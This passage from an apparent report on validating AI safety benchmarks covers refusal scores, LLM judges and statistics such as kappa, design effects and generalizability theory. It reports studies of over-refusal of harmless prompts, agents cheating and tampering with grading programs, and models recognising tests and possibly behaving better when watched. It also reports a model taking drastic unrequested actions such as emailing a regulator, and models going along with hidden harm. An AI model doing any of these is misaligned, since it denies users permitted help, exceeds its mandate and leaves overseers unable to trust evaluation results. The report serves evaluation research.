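| Sampled tasks at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

A high share of the benchmarks defined the phenomenon they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested. Alignment benchmarks were often in this group, with targets such as "harmlessness". Sampling was also weak. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

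Some of these figures are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's figures for reuse are also inconsistent. The results section has 42.6% for existing benchmarks alone, but the recommendations have 38.2% for existing benchmarks and human exams together, and the combined share cannot be smaller. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36 articles) were about alignment, and the review did not cover tests that companies publish outside conferences, so it provides little evidence on how commercial scorers compare with academics.

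Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, by controlling for other skills that the tasks require, such as following a strict output format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole task space, and check their quality.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, explain any changes and compare results with the original.
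5. Prepare for contamination (test items leaking into training data), for example by holding some tasks back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail because of the phenomenon or for some unrelated reason.
8. Justify the construct validity of the benchmark, from the choice of tasks to its relevance in the real world.

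The paper suggests publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. This would give buyers much of what they need for the scoring and generalisation steps. It would help less with the decision step, because the checklist covers how a benchmark is made, while a buyer's decision depends on facts about the buyer.

The advice on reuse and contamination is especially relevant to the Safety Index, since four of its five evaluations come from public sources. Developers may have trained on the published requests, deliberately or not, and a model that has learned to refuse those particular requests could still comply with new ones. Artificial Analysis could test for this by writing new requests for the same cells of the grid and comparing the refusal rates. If a model refuses 95% of the public requests and 80% of equally difficult new ones, its score describes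 its behaviour on the public requests better than its behaviour across the domain.

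## Checking how the answers and the grades come about

Even on well-chosen tasks, a model can score well for reasons unrelated to the property the score is named after. When a request for malware gets a short apology, the scorer counts a refusal. The model may have recognised the danger, but it may also have recognised a test or misunderstood the request, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. The score is the same in every case, but a buyer should expect different behaviour from the model afterwards.

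Testers call evidence about how answers and grades come about *response process evidence*. They collect it from people by asking them to think aloud or by timing them. When the test taker is a model, they can read the whole transcript, including the tool calls and often some written reasoning, and they can rerun the task with one detail changed. The rerun is usually better evidence, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

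### Good answers for the wrong reasons

| What happened | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognised a test | An agent leaves other people's files alone because it suspects that someone is watching | Make the task more realistic and compare |
| The model misread the format | A chatbot picks the letter of the harmless option without connecting it to the option | Shuffle or rename the options |
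| The model lacked the skill | An agent never tampers with the grading program because it cannot find it | Ask for the same steps in a task that permits them |
| The model exploited a flaw in the task | An agent gets a clean result by a route the judge does not look at | Read successful runs and compare them with the intended solution |
| A filter refused | A separate program blocked the request | Look for error codes, or test without the filter |

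Lack of skill is easy to overlook because the result is reassuring. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an argument for testing models both with and without their safeguards, points out that a model may look safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm, which is no comfort about its successor. Consider two agents that each tamper with the grading program in 4% of runs. Told that tampering is allowed, one manages it in 90% of runs and the other in 20%. The first agent tampers in roughly one in 23 of the runs where it could, and the second in one in five. (The numbers are invented, and the division assumes that permission doesn't change how hard the agent tries.)

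The answer format can substantially change a model's ratings. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 11 open models rate symptoms in 189 interviews, using many different wordings and answer formats. When Lin kept the interviews and symptom descriptions the same but reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. A behavioural test that asks a model to choose between lettered courses of action could have the same problem.

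A model may also refuse a dangerous request because it refuses nearly everything on the subject. *RefusalBench*, a test of 19 leading models on biological research prompts, therefore includes both harmless prompts and 15 that every model should refuse. Nine models on its leaderboard refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Among them, Grok 4.20 refuses 3% of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refuses 91%. The leaderboard subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on dangerous ones to get Youden's J. Grok 4.20 scores at least 0.92 and Kimi K2.6 at most 0.09, so Kimi K2.6's refusals are very weak evidence of whether it can tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

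### Was it the model that refused?

An outside tester who uses a developer's own service measures the model and any safety filter together.

In its first round, in May 2026, *RefusalBench* found refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6% on identical prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere (95% interval 5.7 to 78, after allowing for the small number of models), and 99.8% of those refusals carried the same safety-policy code. *RefusalBench* concludes that the effect probably comes from the access path (the route by which a user reaches the model) rather than the model's weights.

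Artificial Analysis leaves filters off only for open-weight models, so the conclusions a reader can draw from the Safety Index depend on which two models they compare.

| Comparison | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two proprietary models | Which developer's service refuses more reliably on these requests | Which model would refuse more reliably without its filters |
| Two open-weight models | Which model refuses more reliably on its own | How either would do in a product with filters |
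| A proprietary and an open-weight model | Which gives less help to an attacker who takes an easy route to each | Which developer trained its model to be more careful |

The last comparison can mislead. Suppose a proprietary model would refuse 80% of harmful requests on its own, and its filter stops three quarters of the rest, so the service refuses 95%. An open-weight model that refuses 90% without a filter would rank lower, even though the model itself refuses more. With an equally good filter, it would reach 97.5%. Filters can also block harmless requests, so a proprietary model may lose points for unnecessary refusals that its filter caused.

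An open-weight model's refusal rate in the index overstates the resistance a skilled attacker would meet, because the attacker can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing.

A buyer of a proprietary model should ask which part of the system produced the refusals, because the developer can change a filter overnight without renaming the model. The buyer can start with the section headed "How did models refuse?" in the launch article for the Safety Index. If service logs don't show which part refused, the scorer needs the developer's help to run the same requests with the filters switched off.

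Developers who give such access should not keep the test items, because these could help their next model recognise the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that external evaluations of its models use settings that prevent Anthropic from storing the content.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular threat to the validity of behavioural scores, because a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests. It is less of a problem for capability tests, since recognising a test does not make a model better at, for example, mathematics, though the model might underperform on purpose.

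*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in Petri, a tool that developers and outside testers use to look for misconduct. One language model, which this report calls the *prober*, invents a scenario, talks to the tested model and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls.

One measure of test awareness is how often the tested model remarks that the scenario looks like a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues, in which some models did so in 17–21% of Petri runs. This is a lower bound, because a model can notice without mentioning it. Another measure comes from showing the model a test transcript and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test, so 50% means it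 can't tell them apart. This measure is probably closer to an upper bound, because a test is easier to spot when the model has a real conversation for comparison and is asked directly.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making the tests more realistic. In *critique refinement*, the prober drafts four versions of each move, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the prober revises each one twice. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The second technique, used only for coding tasks, runs the tested model inside a real coding agent's software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in actual use.

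| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary test | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding test | With real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not included | not included | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Using both techniques together on coding tasks worked better than using either alone, but most of the models still identified the test more than nine times in ten. The models in the table are older than those at the top of the December rankings, and nothing here suggests that newer models would identify the test less often.

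More realistic tests also brought out different kinds of misconduct. The judge's overall rating of concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad score in the ordinary tests came from drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it came across blatant wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The realistic tests seldom created such situations. Sonnet 4.6 often went along with harm that the prober had hidden in routine work, although it had refused a more obvious version. Such shifts could change a ranking even if no model were deliberately behaving better in tests.

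Real conversations rarely lead straight to the behaviour a scorer wants to observe, so the prober strayed further from its assigned topic as the tests became more realistic, most of all with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using about the same amount of computing on longer tests, with 235 moves by the prober instead of 30. Picking the worst branch of each long test turned up more misconduct than critique refinement did, but the transcripts were less realistic. The long tests might therefore suit a scorer who wants to know what a model can be pushed into, but estimating ordinary behaviour requires the realistic ones.

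A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. If they did, the effect on a score would depend on how often they recognised the test. If a model recognises a share *a* of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, a measured misconduct rate of *m* means a rate of *m* / (1 − *a*) in the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra's measured cheating rate of 0.8% would then mean a rate of 1.0% in the other runs if *a* were 20%, and 16% if *a* were 95%. Both values of *a* are assumptions, but the difference between the results shows why a scorer should report some measure of awareness next to a very low rate of misconduct. Testers can also start from real conversations instead of invented ones, an approach that belongs with evidence about real use.

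### Reading transcripts for cheating

An agent may also get a good result by exploiting a flaw in the task. At the end of 2025, CAISI, the AI standards centre within the US standards agency, published advice on finding such cases, after searching its own test logs. The advice is mainly about capability tests, where cheating inflates the score.

CAISI recommends using language models to read the transcripts, since people can't read them all and spot checks may miss rare events. It suggests starting with a reviewer model that flags too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People then check the flagged cases and narrow the rules for flagging. The reviewer model should cite the number of the message that shows the problem, and the evaluators should keep the human verdicts to test later versions of the reviewer.

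The reviewers were more accurate when CAISI gave them the intended solution and whether the agent had solved the task, and when the instructions included examples of both cheating and acceptable behaviour. Using several reviewer models also helped. Their disagreements often showed where a rule was unclear, and combining their verdicts reduced the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

Some apparent cheating came from badly written rules. When CAISI tested whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities, it originally forbade them to look up any further details about the vulnerability. But its staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rule allows this and forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attack code. Reviewers also raised fewer false alarms with the clearer rules.

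Gray Swan's Reward Hacking score measures cheating, so each case the reviewer misses makes the agent look more honest. Skilled agents might cheat in ways that are harder to spot, and would then gain the most from these misses. If a rule is unclear, the reviewer could also record an agent's reasonable reading of the task as a violation, which would make the agent look less honest.

CAISI also asks evaluators to share their transcripts, or a representative part of them. It learned from other evaluators' published logs that they had run a well-known coding test without internet access, which CAISI had allowed. NIST (2025) warns in the same guidance that cheating may become a larger threat as models get better at finding new ways to cheat. A method of reviewing transcripts that worked on last year's models therefore needs to be checked again on this year's.

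### Validating the judge

Most scorers can't have people grade every answer, so they use a language model as the judge. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists errors by the evaluator model among the sources of its "substantial uncertainty". A scorer should also measure those errors by comparing the judge with people on a sample of the transcripts it will grade.

The first step is to write a rubric that turns the definition of the construct into grading decisions. For Gray Swan's scenario about freeing disk space, the rubric would need a rule for whether deleting another team's file counts as cheating if the agent reports it afterwards. Human graders and the judge model should use the same rubric. Asking the judge about one property at a time also seems better. Ahlqvist and colleagues marked 65 transcripts by hand for signs of evaluation awareness, and a judge that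 graded one property per call agreed with their marks better than one that graded the whole list at once.

The people who grade the sample should not know the judge's verdict or which model produced the transcript. At least two of them should grade each transcript independently, because we should not expect the judge to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

A simple random sample is a poor choice when violations are rare. If agents cheat in 4% of runs, 300 random transcripts contain about 12 cases, perhaps only one or two of them serious. The scorer should therefore sample separately from runs that the judge rated as serious, minor or clean, and then weight the results to represent the full set. In a simplified example with two groups, the judge flags 300 of 10,000 runs. People grade 150 of the flagged runs and find cheating in 50. They also grade 300 of the 9,700 unflagged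 runs and find cheating in 9. Scaling up gives 100 cases that the judge caught and 291 that it missed, so it caught about 26%. Because the estimate of missed cases is based on only nine, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

Scaled down to 1,000 runs and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Judge: cheated | Judge: did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: cheated | 10 | 30 | 40 |
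| People: did not cheat | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Judge and people agree on 950 of 1,000 runs, or 95%, which sounds excellent. But a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 96%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both raters kept their overall rates but gave their verdicts independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the table, people find cheating in 4% of runs and the judge in 3%, so pₑ = 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.932. That gives κ = (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26, compared with 0 for the judge that never flags anything.

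Kappa reveals the problem but doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes, and it also varies with the number of violations in the sample. The scorer should therefore also report the judge's miss rate, here 75% (30 of 40 violations), and its false-alarm rate, here 2.1% (20 of 960 clean runs).

These rates show what happens to the published score. The judge reports a cheating rate of 3%, quite close to the true 4%, because false alarms make up for some of the misses. For an agent that cheats in 20% of runs, the same judge would report only 6.7%. One agent cheats five times as often as the other, but its score is only a little over twice as high. With *s* for the share of violations the judge catches, *f* for its false alarm rate and *q* for the rate it reports, the scorer can estimate the true rate as

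(q − f) / (s − f).

For the first agent, this recovers the 4%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates and assumes that they are the same for every tested model. A scorer should check that assumption by grading samples from several models, especially ones that might conceal their cheating better.

The scorer has to repeat the exercise whenever the judge changes, including when the provider updates it. Two tests with the same name may use different judges. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry, the version of this refusal test on Stanford's HELM leaderboard sends each request directly and grades the reply with its own classifier. The original wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses another classifier. No table lists the effects of changing judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares judges within two model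 families on four datasets, and warns that this is too little to support general rules for choosing a judge.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in about 541,000 judgements, the largest such comparison so far. They mostly asked the judges which of two answers was better. They compared the verdicts with existing labels from three benchmarks, then repeated some of the comparisons and swapped the order of the answers.

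Two of the judges gave almost the same verdicts each time but favoured answers in one of the two positions. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but one position won about 69% of the time even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder bias, with a reliability of 0.988 and one position winning about 62% of the time. A scorer who reports only a judge's test-retest reliability has therefore not shown that its grades are right.

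Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can't explain the whole gap. They estimate chance agreement on this benchmark at about one third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. The difference is probably because their raw agreement leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa includes them. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but kappa and raw agreement should be calculated on the same items.

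A judge's quality on one kind of material was a poor guide to its quality on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The judges' kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Whether an agent deleted a file is also a matter of fact, so the choice of judge may matter a lot when scoring such behaviour.

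Norman and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, reporting kappa, swapping the positions, repeating each judgement at least three times, using at least two different benchmarks, and checking any very consistent judge for position bias. A judge that grades single transcripts has no positions to swap, but a scorer can vary the order of the grading categories or the evidence. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) also recommends separate evidence that the judging is useful for the particular task. In its study of 102 items, the judging passed every check on duplicates but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

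### What an audit of essay graders adds

Two examiners can rank essays in much the same order while one gives far lower marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 language models for this and other classic examiner faults. All 12 graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 also graded 1,400 English essays, because one model had become unavailable. Each model graded each essay at least three times. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, although the evidence for this comes from the author's own records.

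The models differed most in *severity*. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Correlation with the human marks, the usual check, would not have revealed this difference because it was similar for all 12 models (0.47 to 0.56). On the English essays, the models' average marks spread over 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

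A grader's severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human marks but failed by those of Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh model. Adjusting the model's marks using 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed despite failing by the human marks.

The audit also looked for *halo*, which occurs when a grader's general impression affects the marks for separate qualities. The planned analysis, which compared models grading the Brazilian essays with trained people grading the English ones, suggested that the models had slightly more halo. When Sunkavalli had the models grade the same English essays as the people, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human graders. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. In a follow-up test, grading each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo, which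 fits what Ahlqvist and colleagues found about judges of behaviour.

*Dependability*, or how well a model reproduces its own marks, was high. Nine of the 12 models reached the usual standard of 0.80 with a single grading, and the other three needed two. But averaging more gradings did not make the marks accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model was further from a trained grader's marks than a second trained grader was. Averaging removes random variation, but it does not correct a model that consistently marks 100 points too low.

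New versions of a grading model changed the marks considerably. Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the study had a detectable effect, the smallest of which was 19 points. One model became unavailable halfway through the study. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five changes, but the smallest needed about 100 essays. A scorer can check for such changes by regrading a fixed set of transcripts with both versions.

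Sunkavalli states that the findings are about essay grading, not language model judges in general. But Lin found a similar pattern in depression interviews. Of two models that were almost equally good at ranking people by their risk of depression, one would have flagged 24 out of every 100 people and the other 80. The choice of model also accounted for more of the variation in scores than the patient did. Adjusting the cut-off with 40 labelled interviews raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%, but the models still disagreed about one person in five.

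The lesson about severity probably applies best to judges that rate behaviour by degree, such as by scoring how deceptive an answer is from 1 to 10. If every answer above 5 counts as a violation, a harsher judge will find more violations in the same transcripts. The ranking of models may hold under a different judge, since each judge grades every model, but a published rate or a pass mark would not. Judges should differ less when they decide a plain fact, such as whether the agent edited the grading program. The effect sizes measured on school essays do not carry over at all, so they can't be used to adjust a cheating rate.

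A judge of behaviour needs more than the final message, unlike an essay grader, who has everything on the page. In some Arena runs, a model acted before refusing, so a judge who saw only the refusal could miss the action.

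## Measuring how much a score would change on repetition

If Gray Swan ran its Reward Hacking benchmark again, Claude Opus 5.5 would probably not score exactly 4.1%. Repeating the same 25 scenarios would show how much the score varies by chance between runs. Using 25 new scenarios would also show how much it depends on the choice of scenarios, and the score would probably change more. A scorer who publishes a margin of error therefore has to say which kind of repetition the margin covers.

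### What counts as a repetition

How much a score would change on repetition depends on the claim it is used to support. A repetition keeps the conditions specified in the claim and varies those the claim is meant to generalise over. For the claim "Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in these 25 scenarios", the scenarios stay fixed and only the runs vary. The claim "Opus 5.5 seldom cheats at ordinary work" is also meant to cover scenarios that nobody has written yet, so the scenarios must vary too.

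| What can vary | A claim that has to hold across it | How to estimate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | "Seldom cheats at ordinary work" | Compare results between scenarios |
| Reruns | Nearly any claim, since a model can act differently each time | Run every scenario several times |
| Prompt wording | "Seldom cheats, however the customer phrases the task" | Write several versions of each prompt |
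| Prober | "Resists pressure from users", when another model plays the user | Repeat the test with a second prober |
| Judge | Any rate quoted without naming the judge | Have a second judge grade the same transcripts |
| Model version | "Anthropic's agents seldom cheat" | Test several versions |
| Date | "Seldom cheats", said months after the test | Repeat part of the test at intervals |

Few claims need to hold across all seven. A company that will use one version of a model for three months can ignore the other versions, but it should care how much the score changes with the wording of prompts, because its staff will write their own.

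A scorer who writes each prompt only once may overlook how much the score depends on wording. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to the start of a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line therefore doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A line that mentions testing is also likely to affect scores more than an ordinary change of phrasing.

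In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried three prompts on 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but stricter prompts raised it in four models. The study has 1,518 transcripts, one for each combination of model, task and prompt. Each model therefore has 23 runs per prompt, and one extra case of cheating adds 4.3 percentage points to its rate, so some of those four increases might be luck. Repeated runs would have helped separate the effect of wording from variation between runs.

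### Standard errors when runs share a scenario

The *standard error* of a score is the standard deviation the score would have over many repetitions. For a rate *p* based on *n* independent runs, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, a scorer can divide the difference between their scores by the standard error of that difference. The result, *z*, conventionally counts as statistically significant if it is above 1.96.

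The calculation below uses GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Opus 5.5's 4.1% as an example. Faisal does not report how many variants each scenario has, so the calculation uses an assumed 40 runs per scenario (say, eight variants with five runs each), or 1,000 runs per model.

If all 1,000 runs were independent, the standard errors would be 0.28 points for Astra and 0.63 for Opus 5.5. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.69 points. The difference of 3.3 points would then have a *z* of 4.8, which would leave very little doubt that Astra cheats less.

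Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. An agent that deletes another team's file in one run will probably delete it in many of the others, so the fortieth run adds less information than the first. The *within-scenario correlation* ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all the runs of a scenario end the same way.

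The earlier correction for models from the same family works here too, with scenarios in place of families. With 40 runs per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, called the *design effect*. The 1,000 runs count as about 79 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference rises from 0.69 to about 2.45 points. The *z* falls from 4.8 to about 1.35. The 95% interval for the difference now runs from −1.5 to 8.1 points, so the data would be compatible with Astra cheating slightly more than Opus 5.5. (The formula is itself rough here, because 0.8% of 79 runs is less than one run.)

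Such clustering does occur. On another benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but almost never outside two environments.

The larger standard error applies only if the claim extends to other scenarios. If the claim concerns these 25 alone, differences between scenarios do not add error, and *z* is about 5.7 under the same assumptions. Gray Swan could therefore be nearly certain that Astra cheated less in these 25 scenarios, while a buyer remains unsure whether it would cheat less in others.

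### Why more reruns do not replace more scenarios

The next table gives the standard error for a model with a cheating rate of 4.1%, again assuming a within-scenario correlation of 0.3.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
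| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 |

Going from 1,000 to 25,000 runs of the same 25 scenarios makes almost no difference to the standard error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 25 scenarios. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 200 scenarios cuts the standard error by more than half.

A scorer can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. Suppose the true rates are 0.8% and 4.1%, and the scorer wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With 40 runs per scenario, that takes about 108 scenarios, or 4,320 runs per model. With five runs per scenario, it takes about 150 scenarios but only 750 runs per model, fewer than in the original example. Writing new scenarios takes more work than rerunning old ones, which probably explains why scorers prefer reruns. Minor variants of an old scenario are easier to write than new scenarios, but they tend to produce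 the same behaviour as the original and so add less information.

### What the published interval adds

The one real figure to compare with these assumptions is Faisal's confidence interval for Opus 5.5, which runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. That is somewhat smaller than the 2.2 points in the example, and about what 140 independent runs would give.

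If Astra's score is also based on the equivalent of 140 independent runs, the difference between the models has a *z* of about 1.8. Even if Astra's rate were known exactly, *z* would only reach 1.96. The evidence for a real difference is stronger than in the worked example, but still borderline. No plausible standard error would change the order of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, at 50.9%.

A buyer should ask how the scorer calculated the interval. An interval equivalent to 140 independent runs could come from 1,000 runs with a within-scenario correlation of about 0.16, or from only about 140 runs that the scorer treated as independent. In the second case, the interval ignores the clustering and is too narrow for any claim about other scenarios.

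The calculations so far also treat the two scores as unrelated, although both models were tested on the same scenarios. If some scenarios make every model more likely to cheat, a test that happens to include many of them will raise both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less than the calculations assume. A *paired comparison* accounts for this by calculating the difference within each scenario and then averaging the 25 differences. In the worked example, if the two models' cheating rates had a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, pairing would raise *z* from 1.35 to about 1.7.

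A *cluster bootstrap* does not require assuming any correlations. A computer draws 25 scenarios at random from the original 25, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of both models' runs for each scenario it draws, then recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Resampling scenarios can also show how concentrated the cheating is. If all of Opus 5.5's cheating came from one scenario, a random draw of 25 scenarios would miss it 36% of the time (0.96²⁵), and the interval for its score would start at zero. The lower end would be above zero only if Opus 5.5 cheated in at least four scenarios. The published lower end is 1.2%, so if Gray Swan did resample scenarios, the cheating was not confined to one situation.

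With only 25 scenarios, even a cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that are a little too narrow. The scenarios also share 11 environments, and scenarios in the same environment may resemble each other. A cautious scorer would resample whole environments, and readers can try this with the published results for each environment. Comparing every pair of the 20 models takes 190 comparisons, and about nine or ten of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all the models were equally honest.

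### From reliability coefficients to generalizability theory

Psychological testers often report a *reliability coefficient* instead of a standard error. It is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test, taken by the same people. In theory, this equals the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between test takers:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

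The reliability coefficient depends on which models are tested. With the assumed values from the worked example, the nine cheating rates in the earlier table of Gray Swan's results would have a reliability of about 0.97. For the four lowest-scoring models alone, it would be about 0.07, because their scores differ by little more than their errors. The coefficient for the whole list could therefore be high even if the order of the top models is mostly due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is more useful to a buyer choosing between the top models.

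A single coefficient also doesn't show where the error comes from. Lee Cronbach, who had helped to introduce construct validity, later developed *generalizability theory* with his colleagues to deal with this. The theory divides the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source and one for each combination of sources. Consider a test in which every model attempts the same *S* scenarios, *R* times each, and each of *J* judges grades every transcript. When the scorer compares models by their averages, the error variance of each average is

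V(ms)/S + V(mj)/J + V(r)/(SR) + V(msj)/(SJ) + V(e)/(SRJ).

| Term | What causes it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| V(ms)/S | A scenario brings out more cheating in one model than in others | More scenarios |
| V(mj)/J | A judge is unusually harsh or lenient towards one model | More judges |
| V(r)/(SR) | A model acts differently from run to run | More scenarios or reruns |
| V(msj)/(SJ) | A judge is unusually harsh towards one model in one scenario | More scenarios or judges |
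| V(e)/(SRJ) | Whatever remains, such as a slip in grading one transcript | More of any of them |

As the number of reruns, *R*, grows, two of the five terms shrink towards zero and the other three don't change. Adding scenarios doesn't reduce the error from the judge's bias towards a particular model either. If that bias has a standard deviation of two points and there is only one judge, the standard error can't fall below two points, however many scenarios the scorer adds.

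A claim about a model's actual rate, such as "Opus 5.5 cheats in about 4% of runs", needs three more terms: V(s)/S for scenarios that are hard for every model, V(j)/J for judges who are harsh to every model, and V(sj)/(SJ) for judges who are harsh about particular scenarios. These terms cancel out when models are compared because they affect all the models equally.

The scorer runs a pilot with at least two scenarios, two reruns and two judges, estimates the variance components with standard statistical software, and then works out which mix of the three gives the smallest error within the budget. The pilot needs at least two judges because a single judge's bias towards a model can't be distinguished from the model's own behaviour. A prober adds another set of variance components, which behave like those for judges.

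### The SimpleAudit study

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, applied a simpler analysis of this kind to SimpleAudit, an open-source tool they built. They had in mind a Norwegian public agency that wants to know which of several models is safest in Norwegian but has no test with known correct answers. In SimpleAudit, the judge grades each conversation between the prober and the tested model from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled from 0 to 100.

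Without correct answers to compare with, they propose three requirements that a scoring tool should meet:

1. *Responsiveness*: the score separates models that differ in safety but have similar capabilities.
2. *Target sensitivity*: the score depends more on the tested model than on the prober or the judge.
3. *Reproducibility*: the score settles down over repeated runs.

The test of the tool used Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, each in an ordinary version and a version with its refusals removed. Probers and judges came from the same family and were at least as large as the tested model. Each combination ran ten times on one pack of eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and the law.

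To measure responsiveness, Gautam and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of the altered one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. With the two larger judges and probers, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The lowest value has a wide interval, from 0.71 to 1.00, because it is based on only ten runs of each model. A model without refusals is also easy to tell apart from an ordinary one, so a tool that can do this may still be unable to separate two ordinary models, which is the choice buyers usually face.

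For target sensitivity, partial η² was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the prober and 0.25 for the judge. Each value is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the three are not shares of the total variance and can add up to more than 1. The shares of the total are roughly 38% for the tested model, 14% for the prober and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained. They are approximate because the design left out some combinations. When the analysis included only the ordinary models, the tested model still had the largest effect, but its interval slightly overlapped the prober's.

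To assess reproducibility, Gautam and colleagues measured how far the average of a subset of runs was from the average of all ten. For the ordinary models, the gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They conclude that ten runs are enough to determine a score to within about one point.

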